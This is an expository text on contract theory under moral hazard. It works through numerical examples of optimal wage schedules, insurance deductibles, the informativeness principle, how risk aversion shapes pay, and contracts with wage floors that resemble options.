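Real contracts rarely pay less for a better result. One explanation is that the agent could spoil her own work. Under Stole's probabilities, an agent with a fair result would damage it to collect the $134.52 paid for a poor one. The principal then has to pay the same for poor and fair results, and his best wages are $90.25 for either of them and $210.25 for a good one. Expected pay rises from $147.21 to $150.25 because he can no longer set different wages for poor and fair results to separate bad luck from idleness.

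### The repairman's wage

Holmstrom's example of a machine repairman shows how the formula works when effort is continuous. The machine runs for a time x before it fails, and x has an exponential distribution whose mean is the repairman's effort a. Each unit of running time is worth one unit of money to a risk-neutral principal. The repairman's utility is 2√w − a², where w is his wage.

The score is (x − a)/a², which is positive when the machine outlasts its expected life. Since 1/u′(w) = √w, the formula becomes

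√w(x) = λ + μ(x − a)/a²

For the repairman to choose effort a, the average of 2√w × score must equal his marginal cost of effort, 2a. The variance of the score is 1/a², so the condition becomes 2μ/a² = 2a, which gives μ = a³. Incentives therefore become expensive quickly as the principal asks for more effort.

Holmstrom treats λ as a fixed weight on the repairman's utility and chooses the effort that maximises the principal's profit plus λ times that utility. With the wage above, the sum is a + λ² − a⁴ − λa², and the best effort satisfies 4a³ + 2λa = 1. If effort were observable, the wage would be a flat λ² and effort would be 1/(2λ). For λ = ½ the two solutions are:

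| | First best | Second best |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (average running time) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Wage | 1/4 | (x/2 + 1/4)² |
| Average wage | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| Principal's profit | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| Repairman's utility | 0 | 3/4 |
| Profit + ½ × utility | 3/4 | 9/16 |

Hidden effort lowers the repairman's effort by about a third if his utility is held constant. If the principal could observe effort and had to give the repairman the same utility of 3/4 as in the second best, the principal would ask for an effort of about 0.76 and earn about 0.32. The drop looks like a half when the weight is held fixed instead, partly because the fixed weight leaves the repairman better off in the second best.

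The repairman gets 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it lasts for its average life of 1/2, and 25/16 if it lasts for 2. The schedule curves upward because of his particular utility function. After 1.5, each further unit of time adds more to his pay than it is worth to the principal. Runs that long happen only about 5% of the time and are strong evidence of effort.

Holmstrom then adds a component that the repairman can't influence and that can also stop the machine. Suppose this component lasts 1/2 on average, and the principal still wants an effort of 1/2 and has to give the repairman a utility of 3/4. If nobody can tell which part failed, the best wage for a running time of x is 4x². If they can tell, it is x² when the repairman's part failed and (x + ½)² when the other part did, so he earns more for the same running time when the failure was outside his control. Both contracts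 give him the same incentive and the same utility, but average pay is 0.5 when the cause is unknown and 0.375 when it is known.

### Why insurance policies have deductibles

In accident insurance, the customer is the agent, and her care is the effort the insurer can't see. Suppose a careful driver has an accident with probability 0.1 and a careless one with probability 0.2. If care doesn't affect how much damage an accident does, the score is −1 after every accident, large or small. The driver should therefore bear the same loss in every accident, so the policy should pay all the damage above a fixed deductible.

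Suppose the driver has $10,000 left after paying her premium, her utility of money is again √w, and taking care lowers her utility by 0.5 units. Care reduces the chance of an accident by 0.1, so the deductible must lower her utility by 0.5/0.1 = 5 units to make care worthwhile. A fall in utility from 100 to 95 leaves her with $9,025, so the deductible is $975. Under this formula, she would pay $975 even for a $200 scratch. She would not report the scratch, so she bears losses below $975 herself.

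Arrow had already explained deductibles without appealing to moral hazard, as Holmstrom points out. In Arrow's argument, a deductible can be best because the insurer adds a margin to the premium to cover its own costs.

The effect of moral hazard on the best policy depends on whether care changes the chance of an accident or the damage it does. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, consider the case in which care reduces only the damage. A homeowner can't prevent an earthquake, but she can secure her shelves. Low damage is then evidence of care, so the formula would pay her more than her loss after a slightly damaging earthquake. But she could then profit by breaking a few things herself. The best policy that removes this incentive covers small losses in full and large losses only in part.

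Parra and Winter acknowledge that real policies don't look like this, and conclude only that deductibles are a relatively poor tool when care mainly limits the damage. They also prove that, in both cases, some insurance is always worth buying but full insurance is never best. The first dollars of cover reduce the customer's risk while she still bears nearly all of any loss, so her carelessness costs the insurer almost nothing. The last dollars remove hardly any risk but still weaken her reason to take care.

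### The informativeness principle

The principal can often observe a signal y besides the result x, such as a supervisor's report or the performance of other workers. The formula still holds, but the score can now depend on both x and y. For a given x, the wage should vary with y if and only if the score does.

This is the informativeness principle, which Holmstrom and Shavell published in 1979: a signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the result already carries. A signal is useless when the joint density splits into two parts,

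f(x, y|a) = g(x|a)·h(y|x)

so that effort affects y only through x. For example, a customer's complaint that depends only on how good the result was adds nothing to a contract that already uses the result. Nor does a coin toss. Adding it to the contract would increase the agent's risk without giving her any more reason to work.

Even a weak signal of effort can be useful. Suppose a supervisor checks once during the three-result job and finds the worker at her bench with probability 0.6 if she is making an effort and 0.5 if she isn't, regardless of the result. Using this signal to set pay reduces the price of the risk from $5.93 to $5.37. After a poor result, the worker gets $82.64 if the supervisor found her at her bench and $39.61 if not. Holmstrom explains that making pay depend slightly on a new signal improves incentives while adding almost no risk.

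The signal can also be about luck instead of effort, as with the cause of the machine's failure. Holmström uses this to correct an accounting rule that people should be paid only for what they control. A salesperson doesn't control her colleagues' sales, but if their sales all fell in the same month as hers, the market was probably weak, and her low sales are weaker evidence that she made little effort. He adds that comparing colleagues can discourage them from helping each other. Removing the effect of the oil price from an oil executive's pay could also distort her investment decisions.

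The informativeness principle doesn't measure how much a signal is worth, and collecting one costs money. Holmstrom shows that the principal can save money by investigating only after bad results, or only at random, and still get an informative signal. He also warns that an informative signal may not help if the principal has limited himself in advance to a simple type of contract, such as a linear one.

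The principle also does not rank two measures when neither contains the other. Hart and Grossman showed that one measure is at least as good as another if the second is a scrambled version of the first, a criterion that comes from the statistician David Blackwell. In 1982 Holmström called it an open question whether measures that fail this criterion can still be ranked for every incentive problem. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, shows that some can. His test compares the combinations of expected utility, one for each true outcome, that the principal can create with payments between zero and a fixed maximum. One measure is at least as cheap as another in every problem he considers exactly when it allows every combination the other allows. His result requires that the agent's action not change her attitude to risk. If neither measure has redundant readings,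 his test gives the same ranking as Blackwell's.

### When the agent has several temptations

So far, the principal has had to deter only one alternative, either idleness or a slightly lower effort. If several alternatives are equally tempting, each adds its own term to the formula:

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ₁[1 − q₁(x)/p(x)] + μ₂[1 − q₂(x)/p(x)] + …

Pay may then not always rise with the result, even if the score does. If the agent is tempted both to work less than the principal intends and to work more, one term rises with the result and the other falls. Hart and Grossman found an example with a finite number of results in which the best wage sometimes falls as the result improves. When results vary continuously, Ke and Ryan prove that an increasing score does guarantee a best contract whose wage never falls, under technical conditions that still allow large deviations to be tempting. In their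 setting, one well-chosen alternative effort is enough to determine the score.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, examine how much of the informativeness principle holds in such cases. A signal that carries no extra information about any possible deviation is still worthless. But to be useful, a signal must be informative about the deviation that tempts the agent. For example, records of office hours can show whether a researcher is shirking, but they don't help if her real temptation is to come in every day and work on a pet project that will probably fail.

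A signal can help distinguish the intended action from every alternative and still be useless for setting the wage, as an example by Chaigneau and colleagues shows. The agent can shirk in two ways, neither of which takes effort, and the signal is either 0 or 1. After a good result, a 1 is less likely under the first way of shirking than under effort, and more likely under the second by the same amount. Paying more for a 1 would discourage the first way and encourage the second equally, so the principal does best to ignore the signal.

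This example depends on an exact balance. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that a signal informative about every deviation is valuable except in a set of cases with measure zero, so almost any small change in the probabilities or effort costs would restore its value. The principle therefore holds for most practical purposes, but an employer who relies on it has to know what the agent would do instead of the job.

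A more serious objection is that the agent may be able to choose any probabilities she likes over the possible results, as *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2024) assumes. Her cost rises as the results improve. She can move a little probability from a fair result to a good one without changing the chance of a poor one. To stop her from moving it in either direction, the difference in utility between the wages for those two results has to equal the marginal cost of the move. The same holds for every pair of results that she produces with positive probability, so her costs determine the whole wage schedule, apart from a constant in utility.

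Such a contract does not use the score. The principal pays the agent the marginal cost of making each result more likely. Pay never falls as the result improves, even if the score does not increase with the result, because an agent who could earn more from a worse result would produce that one and save herself the effort.

The two models suit different jobs. A mechanic who can only choose how careful to be has little control over the odds of each separate result, so the score is a reasonable guide to her pay. Georgiadis and colleagues' model probably fits better when an agent can shape those odds in detail, such as a manager who chooses among many projects.

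## How risk aversion bends the wage schedule

For each result, the wage formula sets 1/u′(w) equal to z = λ + μ·score. The principal solves this equation for the wage w, and the answer depends on the agent's utility function. Two workers with the same odds, and so the same scores, may therefore need schedules that curve in opposite directions.

### From z to pay

Azevedo and Wolff work out this last step for the usual utility functions. The most common family has constant relative risk aversion, γ. Such an agent would give up the same fraction of her income to avoid a gamble over a given percentage of it, however rich she is. Her marginal utility is w^(−γ), so the formula becomes w^γ = z.

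| Utility | u(w) | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | log w | z |
| Constant relative risk aversion γ | w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) | z^(1/γ) |
| Constant absolute risk aversion α | −exp(−αw) | (log z)/α, plus a constant |

The machine repairman's utility of 2√w has γ = ½, so his pay is z² and his schedule curves upward. (If the agent has savings, the table gives her total wealth, and the wage is what remains after subtracting them.)

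When output has a normal, exponential, Poisson or gamma distribution, the score is linear in output, so all the curvature in the wage schedule comes from the agent's utility. With logarithmic utility, pay is also linear in output. If there is a wage floor, pay is flat at the floor and then rises linearly.

### The prudence rule

Let A = −u″/u′ be the agent's absolute risk aversion and P = −u‴/u″ her prudence. An extra dollar of pay raises 1/u′ by A/u′, so the slope of pay in z is

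w′(z) = u′(w)/A(w)

Two things change as pay rises. Marginal utility falls at the proportional rate A for each extra dollar, which makes the slope smaller. Risk aversion falls at the rate P − A, which makes it larger. The net rate of change of the slope is therefore

(P − A) − A = P − 2A

Pay is convex in the score if prudence (P) is more than twice absolute risk aversion (A), and concave if it is less. Chaigneau, Sahuguet and Sinclair-Desgagné (2017) derive this rule in *Prudence and the convexity of compensation contracts*. With constant relative risk aversion γ and wage w, A = γ/w and P = (γ + 1)/w, so pay is convex if γ < 1 and concave if γ > 1. With constant absolute risk aversion, P equals A, so pay is always concave.

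The agent's risk aversion must therefore fall faster than her marginal utility as she gets richer. *Risk aversion, prudence, and compensation* (Chaigneau, 2015) describes the competing advantages of concave and convex pay. Concave pay motivates the agent more because it concentrates incentives at low incomes, where a dollar matters most to her. A prudent agent values convex pay because it protects her from very low incomes.

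If the agent cares only about the mean and variance of her pay, the second advantage disappears. In *Essays on CEO Compensation*, Chaigneau (2009) studies such an agent when output is effort plus symmetric noise, and proves that for every convex contract, some concave contract does better. Under convex pay, harder work moves the agent to a steeper part of the schedule, which makes her income more variable and so discourages effort, whereas under concave pay harder work makes her income safer.

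The rule is about curvature in the score, and the score may have a curvature of its own. Economists often assume that a share price is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm has a normal distribution. The score then rises with the logarithm of the price and flattens as the price goes up. With variance σ² for the log price, pay is convex in the price only where

z < (1/γ − 1)·μ/σ²

Pay is never convex for γ ≥ 1, and for γ = ½ it is convex only when z is below μ/σ², so even an executive with little risk aversion should get concave pay at high prices. Chaigneau's thesis accordingly finds convex pay hard to justify for chief executives whose pay depends on a lognormal share price.

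### The same swing in z at different levels of risk aversion

Suppose a worker earns $144 after a neutral result, and compare what happens when z is half as large again or half as large.

| γ | Pay if z rises by half | Pay if z falls by half | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | × 2.25 | × 0.25 | $324 and $36 |
| 1 | × 1.5 | × 0.5 | $216 and $72 |
| 2 | × 1.22 | × 0.71 | $176 and $102 |
| 4 | × 1.11 | × 0.84 | $159 and $121 |

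At γ = ½ the worker can gain $180 and lose $108. At γ = 4 she can gain about $15 and lose about $23. The more risk-averse worker's pay moves less in both directions, and her losses are now larger than her gains. (An agent who dislikes losses as such, or who overweights small probabilities, needs a different calculation.)

The schedule flattens at the top, but it has no cap, because the slope u′/A gets small without ever reaching zero. At γ = 4, pay doubles when z rises sixteenfold, and with normally distributed output z has no upper limit, so pay has none either. Under constant absolute risk aversion, every doubling of z adds the same number of dollars. Pay stops rising only for some other reason, such as the score levelling off or the principal running out of money.

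### Why μ has to change too

The table holds the swing in z fixed, but the principal can't. A flatter link from z to pay gives the agent less reason to work, so the principal has to raise μ relative to λ until she is willing to work again. The table therefore doesn't show that a more risk-averse agent gets a smaller bonus.

The day's job with two results shows how large this effect can be. We keep the same odds and assume that at every γ the worker is indifferent between $100 for idling and a certain $144 for making an effort, so the first best is always $144. The two constraints then give the good wage a utility of u(144) + c/2 and the bad wage a utility of u(144) − 2c, where c = u(144) − u(100).

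| γ | Wage after a good result | Wage after a bad result | Difference | μ/λ | Expected pay above $144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | $169.00 | $64.00 | $105.00 | 0.17 | $4.00 |
| 1 | $172.80 | $69.44 | $103.36 | 0.27 | $8.13 |
| 2 | $184.62 | $76.60 | $108.02 | 0.40 | $19.01 |
| 4 | $752.48 | $84.37 | $668.11 | 0.50 | $474.86 |

The units of z change with γ, so only the ratio of μ to λ is comparable between rows. After a bad result, z is 33% below λ at γ = ½ and 79% below at γ = 2. The larger swing in z almost exactly offsets the flatter link between z and the wage, so the difference between the two wages hardly changes as γ goes from ½ to 2.

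The last row is correct, though it looks like a mistake. At γ = 4, the worker's utility has an upper limit however high her wage, and the reward she needs brings her very close to it. Above a γ of about 4.01, that reward would have to push her utility past the limit, so no contract can get her to work.

Risk aversion affects the shape of the schedule, the strength of the incentive and the cost to the principal differently. In this job, raising γ from ½ to 1 changes the schedule from convex to linear, slightly weakens the incentive and doubles the cost of the risk to the principal.

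### Whether more risk-averse agents get weaker incentives

In the linear model, the best share falls as the agent's risk aversion r rises. Jullien, Salanié and Salanié (2001) show in *Screening Risk-Averse Agents Under Moral Hazard* that much less is certain outside that model.

Jullien and his co-authors begin by objecting to comparisons like the one in the last table. If effort costs utility rather than money, changing the utility function also changes how the agent trades effort against a certain income. The table holds that trade-off fixed only at an income of $100. At γ = 2, no wage would make the worker work if she could get $400 for idling. They therefore measure the cost of effort in money and, for the contract itself, assume constant absolute risk aversion.

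If we apply their approach to the day's job, with effort costing a flat $44, the difference between the wages that induce effort still doesn't fall steadily as the worker becomes more risk averse. It is $110 when she is almost risk neutral, $106.30 when r is 0.005 per dollar, $106.80 when r is 0.01 and $128.15 when r is 0.02. Effort costs her $44 even if the result is bad, so a very risk-averse worker may prefer to keep the $44 and protect her worst income rather than spend it to make a bad result less likely. The principal then has to widen the difference to induce effort.

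These figures hold effort fixed. A principal who can choose the effort level would normally respond to higher risk aversion by asking for less effort, which has the opposite effect on the pay difference. In Jullien and colleagues' example, the principal chooses the effort level and a failure costs him 10. The probability of failure is 0.1 without effort, and each further unit of effort cuts it by the same proportion. The best pay difference between success and failure falls until the agent's risk aversion reaches 8.4 and then rises. Solving the example gives a difference of about 0.91 at a risk aversion of 5, 0.74 at 8.4 and 0.79 at 9.5.

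This proves that the intuitive rule can fail, but it is little evidence of how often it does. An agent with a risk aversion of 8.4 would pay 0.92 to avoid a coin toss that could lose her 1. If her risk aversion were 10, no difference in pay would induce her to make any effort.

Haubrich (1991) found a reversal with less extreme numbers. In *Risk Aversion, Performance Pay, and the Principal-Agent Problem*, he computed the best contract for a chief executive whose shareholders gain either $300 million or $700 million. The executive chooses among three actions, which are as unpleasant as paying $1,000, $100,000 or $200,000, and each step up adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of the larger gain. With money measured in millions, the executive's share of the $400 million difference is about 1% when risk aversion is 0.125. The share reaches about 3% at higher values but is zero above 0.625,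 because no contract can then make the more demanding actions worthwhile.

When Haubrich puts similar numbers into the linear model, the share falls smoothly, from $47 per $1,000 at a risk aversion of 0.025 to $1.38 at 1. The smoothness seems to come largely from the linear model's assumptions. If there are only a few possible actions, the principal can't ask for slightly less effort as the agent becomes more risk averse. He pays more and more for the same action and then stops trying to induce it.

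So far the principal has known how risk averse the agent is. If he doesn't, he can offer a menu of contracts and let agents choose. Jullien and colleagues can then prove the intuitive result that when two types of agent choose different contracts, the more risk-averse type gets the weaker incentive. This follows because, under fairly mild conditions, a more risk-averse agent needs a larger rise in pay after success to accept a given increase in the penalty for failure. If the principal wants to give the more risk-averse type the stronger incentive, he can't, and he may have to give both types the same contract.

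Weaker incentives need not reduce effort, because effort also reduces the risk the agent faces, and a risk-averse agent may work hard for that reason alone. Jullien and colleagues use this to explain why Chiappori and Salanié found no correlation between how much car insurance drivers buy and how risky they are. Risk-averse drivers want more cover, which weakens their incentive to take care, but they may take care anyway.

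### What a more risk-averse agent costs the principal

The principal's loss from not seeing effort changes more predictably with the agent's risk aversion than the strength of incentives does. Hart and Grossman proved that the loss rises with risk aversion if the agent has constant absolute risk aversion, her cost of effort is monetary, and there are two possible results. *Risk aversion, moral hazard, and the principal's loss* (Chade and Vera de Serio, 2002) extended the proof to any finite number of results. In the day's job with a $44 effort cost, the loss rises from $5.00 to $10.99 to $35.48 as r increases from 0.005 to 0.01 to 0.02, although the pay difference barely changes at first.

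For other preferences, risk aversion is only half of the story. With two results, dividing the required gap in utility by the agent's marginal utility turns it into a gap in dollars, and the usual approximation for a risk premium then gives

price of the risk ≈ ½ · A · p(1 − p) · [c / ((p − q)u′)]²

with A and u′ measured at the first-best wage. The price depends on how much she dislikes risk, and also on how much a dollar is worth to her compared with the burden of effort. Jung (2022) identifies the same two factors in a much more general model in *Effects of changes in preferences in moral hazard problems*.

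A more risk-averse agent can be cheaper to motivate. Take a second worker whose utility is 12·log w, whose effort also lowers her utility by 2 units and whose first-best wage is also $144. She is twice as risk averse as the worker with √w, but an extra dollar at that wage adds twice as much to her utility, so she needs only about half the gap in pay. Her wages are $156.51 and $103.18, and the price of the risk is $1.85 instead of $4. In an earlier version of the work, *An Agents Preferences and the principals Incentive Cost in the Agency Problem*, Jung (2017) also concludes that a principal may prefer the more risk-averse agent.

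The approximation also shows how the price of the risk changes when a better outside offer raises the agent's first-best wage. A dollar is then worth less to her, which makes her more expensive to motivate, but she may also mind risk less. With constant relative risk aversion γ, A/u′² equals γw^(2γ − 1), so the first effect is larger if γ is above ½, and the two cancel at ½. The √w examples have γ = ½, so the price of the risk in them did not depend on the wage level.

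Jung's general condition is that the agent's utility is concave in 1/u′, or equivalently that prudence is at most three times absolute risk aversion. When this condition holds and no floor binds, the principal's cost rises with the first-best wage. It also rises with risk aversion if the value of a dollar relative to effort stays the same. The condition holds whenever γ is at least ½, which includes all agents whose pay is concave and many whose pay is convex.

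### When the principal is prudent

All of this assumes a risk-neutral principal. If he is risk averse, his preferences also bend the schedule. *Incentive Contracts and Downside Risk Sharing* (Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter, 2016) studies a principal who is also prudent (V‴ > 0), meaning that he would rather face uncertainty when things are going well than when they are going badly. Its examples include a patient dealing with a doctor, a food-safety regulator, and a company board with a legal duty of care.

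Such a principal wants the agent to share more of the variation in bad outcomes. Pay should therefore be roughly concave, rising steeply with results when they are poor and more slowly when they are good.

To compare the two sides, Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter use the ratio of the third derivative of utility to the first, which equals prudence times risk aversion. Suppose the principal's ratio is always at least k times the agent's, with k no smaller than 1. Suppose also that neither the score nor the principal's benefit curves upward. Their proof then implies that pay is concave wherever the agent's share of an extra dollar of benefit is at most

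1 / (1 + 1/√k)

If the principal and the agent are equally averse to downside risk, k is 1 and the limit is half of each extra dollar. If k is 4, the limit is two thirds. For an agent with γ = ½, a risk-neutral principal would make pay convex in the score, but a prudent principal can make it concave.

Where the agent's share is larger, they prove only that the schedule is close to concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on it can't lie far above it. The permitted distance shrinks as k grows, but for a schedule whose slope always lies between zero and some maximum, the bound rules nothing out until k exceeds 16. In their numerical example, where both parties have constant relative risk aversion, pay is convex after poor results and concave after good ones, and it is closer to being concave throughout when k is 2 than when k is 1.

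A tax on the principal's profits tends to make the wage schedule less concave. It takes a share of his gains but none of his losses, so he keeps less in good years and is more eager to pass some of the variation in those years on to the agent. The principal's prudence probably matters little in a widely held company, and more when the principal is a patient or an owner whose savings are all in the firm.

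## Withholding pay after bad results

The wage formula pays less for results with lower scores and sets no lower limit on the wage. If output is normally distributed, the score is (x − a)/σ², which falls without limit as output gets worse, so λ + μ·score is negative after bad enough results. The formula sets that sum equal to 1/u′(w), which is never negative, so no wage satisfies the formula after those results.

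The reason is Mirrlees's result that severe enough penalties bring the principal arbitrarily close to the first best.

### A penalty the agent almost never suffers

Suppose the principal pays a flat wage unless output falls below some remote cutoff, in which case the agent loses D units of utility. Let F be the chance of falling below the cutoff at the intended effort, and f the density of output at the cutoff. A little more effort shifts the whole distribution upwards and so reduces F at the rate f. The agent therefore chooses the intended effort if D·f = c′(a). Her average loss from the penalty is D·F, or

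c′(a) · F/f

The principal has to make up this loss by raising the flat wage. With normal noise, F/f shrinks toward zero as the cutoff falls. Disasters become very rare for an agent who works, but slacking raises their probability by an ever larger proportion.

For example, suppose an agent has logarithmic utility and a first-best wage of $1,000. At the intended effort, the extra work needed to raise expected output lowers her utility by half a unit per standard deviation.

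| Cutoff, in standard deviations below expected output | Chance of the penalty | Penalty, in utility | Average loss, in utility | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 9.3 | 0.211 | $1,206 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 113 | 0.152 | $1,163 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 3,736 | 0.118 | $1,126 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 336,000 | 0.096 | $1,101 |
| 10 | about 1 in 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 0.050 | $1,051 |

No best contract exists because the contract in each row costs less than the one above it, and the sequence approaches a flat wage with no penalty, which gives the agent no reason to work.

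The convergence is very slow. With logarithmic utility, the penalty in the first row cuts the wage from $1,235 to 12 cents, and the one in the second row cuts it to a fraction of a cent with more than forty zeros after the decimal point. An ordinary contract that pays $1,871 when output is above its expected level and $534 when it is below costs $1,203 on average, slightly less than the scheme in the first row. The scheme costs less than this contract only with penalties that nobody could carry out.

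The penalty can grow gradually instead of being a sudden drop. Chaigneau (2010) proves in *Aversion to the variability of pay and optimal incentive contracts* that a penalty proportional to the shortfall below a remote cutoff also approaches the first best when noise is normally distributed.

### What the scheme depends on

Mirrlees's scheme works only if the score has no lower limit and the punishment can be made as severe as necessary. In the job with three results, the lowest score is −1.5, so each unit of utility that the worker expects to lose through a penalty gives her at most 1.5 units of incentive. She needs 2 units, so her expected loss is at least 1.33 units of utility, however severe the penalty. If her utility is √w, the punishment is limited too, because the lowest possible wage, zero, gives her a utility of zero.

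Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, rule the scheme out by assuming that every result in a bounded range has positive density at every effort level, which keeps the score bounded. They also show how easily this can fail, using an example in which the agent has logarithmic utility and the result x lies between 0 and 1 with density 1 − e + 2ex, where e is effort. At any effort below 1, the score has a lower limit. At e = 1, the density is 2x, which vanishes at x = 0, so the score falls without limit as x approaches 0. The principal can therefore induce the highest effort at almost its first-best cost, and the multiplier μ falls towards zero as effort approaches 1.

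Holmstrom gives a simpler case, based on work by Frøystein Gjesdal, in which the principal reaches the first best exactly. Output is effort plus noise that is uniform between 0 and 1, so output below the intended effort a* proves that the agent shirked. The principal pays a low wage if output is below a* and the first-best wage otherwise.

A moderate penalty is enough here. If she reduces her effort by 0.1, she gets caught with probability 0.1. A penalty of c′(a*) units therefore deters every deviation, provided that a* is at most 1 and her marginal cost rises with effort. However, the wage has to jump at a*, and Holmstrom notes that earlier writers got similar examples wrong because they looked for the best contract only among smooth schedules.

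### The wage formula with a floor

Real contracts have a floor. The agent may have no savings to pay a fine from, or the law may set a minimum wage. Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels (2008), in *Moral hazard with bounded payments*, the published version of Kadan and Swinkels's paper, characterise the best contract when pay has such limits. With a floor of m and an increasing score, it satisfies

1/u′(w(x)) = max{ 1/u′(m), λ + μ·score(x) }

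The principal pays the floor for any result up to some threshold and follows the usual formula above it. The contract therefore resembles a share option, which pays nothing until the share price passes a set level, the strike price.

To see why this contract is the cheapest, suppose the principal gives the agent one more unit of utility after result x. This costs the principal 1/u′(w) and is worth λ + μ·score to him because it helps meet the two constraints. Above the threshold, the cost equals the value. At the floor, the cost exceeds the value, so the principal would like to pay less but can't. Every other contract that respects the floor either wastes money by paying more there or breaks the equality between cost and value above the threshold.

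A wage floor changes the multipliers, so the principal can't just raise the lowest wages and leave the rest alone. If he raised the wage for a poor result in the three-result job from $57.09 to $81 and changed nothing else, effort would add only 1.57 units to the worker's expected utility from pay, less than its disutility of 2, so she would stop working. He also has to raise the wage for a good result.

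| Floor | Poor | Fair | Good | Expected pay | Worker's surplus, in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $57.09 | $144.00 | $202.27 | $149.93 | 0 |
| $81.00 | $81.00 | $96.69 | $245.44 | $153.06 | 0 |
| $87.11 | $87.11 | $87.11 | $256.00 | $154.67 | 0 |
| $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $277.78 | $171.11 | 0.67 |

With a floor of $81, the good wage has to give the agent a utility of 15.67, which is 6.67 more than the poor wage gives her. This would make her better off than she needs to be to sign, so the principal takes back the excess by cutting the fair wage from $144 to $96.69. The cut doesn't weaken her incentive, because a fair result is equally likely with and without effort.

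When the floor reaches $87.11, the fair wage is at the floor too, and the principal can't cut any other wage without weakening the worker's incentive. Above that level the participation constraint is slack, so the worker would sign for less. Expected pay rises by only $4.74 as the floor goes from nothing to $87.11, then by $16.44 as the floor goes from $87.11 to $100.

### Raising the floor or the outside offer

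Kadan and Swinkels prove that the same pattern holds for a continuous range of results when the principal wants a given effort. While the participation constraint binds, a higher floor raises both the threshold and μ. The agent earns more after the worst and best results, but less over a range in between. Once that constraint is slack, a higher floor raises her pay after every result.

One example is a retail chain that pays the minimum wage plus a commission on sales above a threshold. If the chain pays just enough to keep its staff, a rise in the minimum wage should lead it to set a higher threshold and a higher commission rate. If the staff already earn more than they could elsewhere, the rise should make them better off at every level of sales.

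When the participation constraint is slack, λ is zero, so only results with a positive score earn more than the floor. Paying extra after a result that suggests low effort costs money and weakens the incentive, and the principal has no reason to do it if the agent is already willing to stay. Kadan and Swinkels apply this to managers who get incentive pay on top of an adequate salary. At a company like Procter & Gamble, the main effect of managers' effort is probably not to keep the share price from halving, so rewards should start not far below the current price. Options do this, whereas shares also pay the manager more for a bad price than for a terrible one. In a company close to bankruptcy, the difference between those two prices may be good evidence of effort, and Kadan and Swinkels report that such companies do use shares more.

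A better outside offer has a different effect from a higher floor. With a floor of $100, the job already gives the worker 0.67 more utility than her outside option, so raising her outside utility from 10 to 10.67 changes nothing. If it rises to 11, the principal raises the wage for a fair result to $117.36 and leaves the other two wages as they were. With a continuous range of results, suppose the agent earns more than the floor only after results with positive scores. An outside offer good enough to change the contract then lowers the threshold at which her pay rises above the floor and flattens the schedule beyond it, so she earns slightly less than before after the very best results.

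### A floor that binds although nobody earns it

So far the principal has wanted the same effort whatever the floor. But a floor may change the effort he wants, and then it may hurt him even though he never pays it. Suppose effort adds $52 to expected output in the three-result job. Without a floor, inducing effort costs $49.93 more than paying a flat $100 for no effort, so the principal induces it. With a floor of $81, inducing effort costs $53.06 more, so he pays the flat $100 instead. This wage is $19 above the legal minimum, but without that minimum the worker would have a different contract and would work harder. Her utility is 10 in both cases, so the floor doesn't help her either.

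Jewitt and colleagues show that this can't happen if the cost of inducing effort, without the floor, rises at an increasing rate. Kadan and Swinkels instead require the principal's profit to have a single peak as effort rises. Either condition prevents the principal from switching to a distant effort level whose contract pays more than the floor after every result. Both are hard to verify, because the information in each result changes with the effort the principal wants. An economist who finds that a firm pays all its workers more than the minimum wage therefore can't conclude that the minimum has no effect on them.

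### A contract that is exactly an option

Since logarithmic utility and normal output make pay linear above the floor, the best contract is then exactly an option. Azevedo and Wolff illustrate this with an agent who has $50,000 in savings and produces output with a standard deviation of $50,000. Let the intended effort give an expected output of $100,000, let the wage floor be zero, and count money in thousands. The agent's total wealth is then

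max{ 50, λ + μ(x − 100)/2,500 }

Suppose the two constraints give λ = 80 and μ = 1,250. The threshold is the output x at which 80 + 0.5(x − 100) equals her savings of 50, all in thousands of dollars, so x = 40. She gets half of any output above $40,000 and nothing if output is lower. Her pay is $30,000 at the expected output and averages about $31,400.

A better outside offer raises λ and moves the threshold down. In the other direction, when the participation constraint is slack, λ is zero and pay starts only above the expected output of $100,000. (If her alternatives are poor enough, she may be tempted to give up altogether, and the best contract is then no longer a simple option.)

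### How other signals move the threshold

The principal often knows something besides output, such as how the industry did. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2021), in *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?*, work out what such a signal should do to a contract with a floor. It can't reduce pay that is already at the floor, so it has to work through the threshold or through the slope above it. With logarithmic utility and normal output, they find

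threshold = expected output + (σ²/ζ) · [(savings − λ)/μ − the signal's own score]

where ζ is the effect of a unit of effort on expected output. The agent's share above the threshold is μζ/σ². The contract fixes λ and μ in advance, while expected output, σ² and ζ can all depend on the signal.

In the example ζ is 1. If the signal shows an industry downturn that lowers expected output by $20,000, the threshold falls from $40,000 to $20,000 and the agent's share stays at half. If it shows that the standard deviation was $40,000 this year, output is better evidence of effort, so the threshold rises to $61,600 and her share to 78%. She still earns $30,000 at the expected output, but her pay now responds more strongly to output on both sides of that level. When the threshold is above expected output, as it is for an agent with a slack participation constraint, more precise output lowers the threshold.

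A favorable signal about the agent can therefore raise the threshold. Chaigneau and colleagues use the example of a company with few competitors, perhaps because its manager developed products that drove rivals out. Suppose this signal has a score of 0.004, which on its own would lower the threshold by $10,000. If having few competitors also raises expected output by $20,000, the threshold rises by $10,000 overall.

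This result conflicts with the common practice of using accounting results to decide how many options a manager receives. Accounting results may be evidence of effort or of market conditions, but they probably reveal little about how precisely the share price measures effort. If so, companies should use accounting results to adjust the strike price, not the number of options.

### If the agent doesn't mind risk

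Innes (1990) derived a similarly shaped contract for a risk-neutral agent, but for a different reason. Such an agent values each dollar the same whatever else she earns, so the principal has no reason to spread her pay over several results. He wants to concentrate it where the score is highest, which means on the best results if the score increases with the result.

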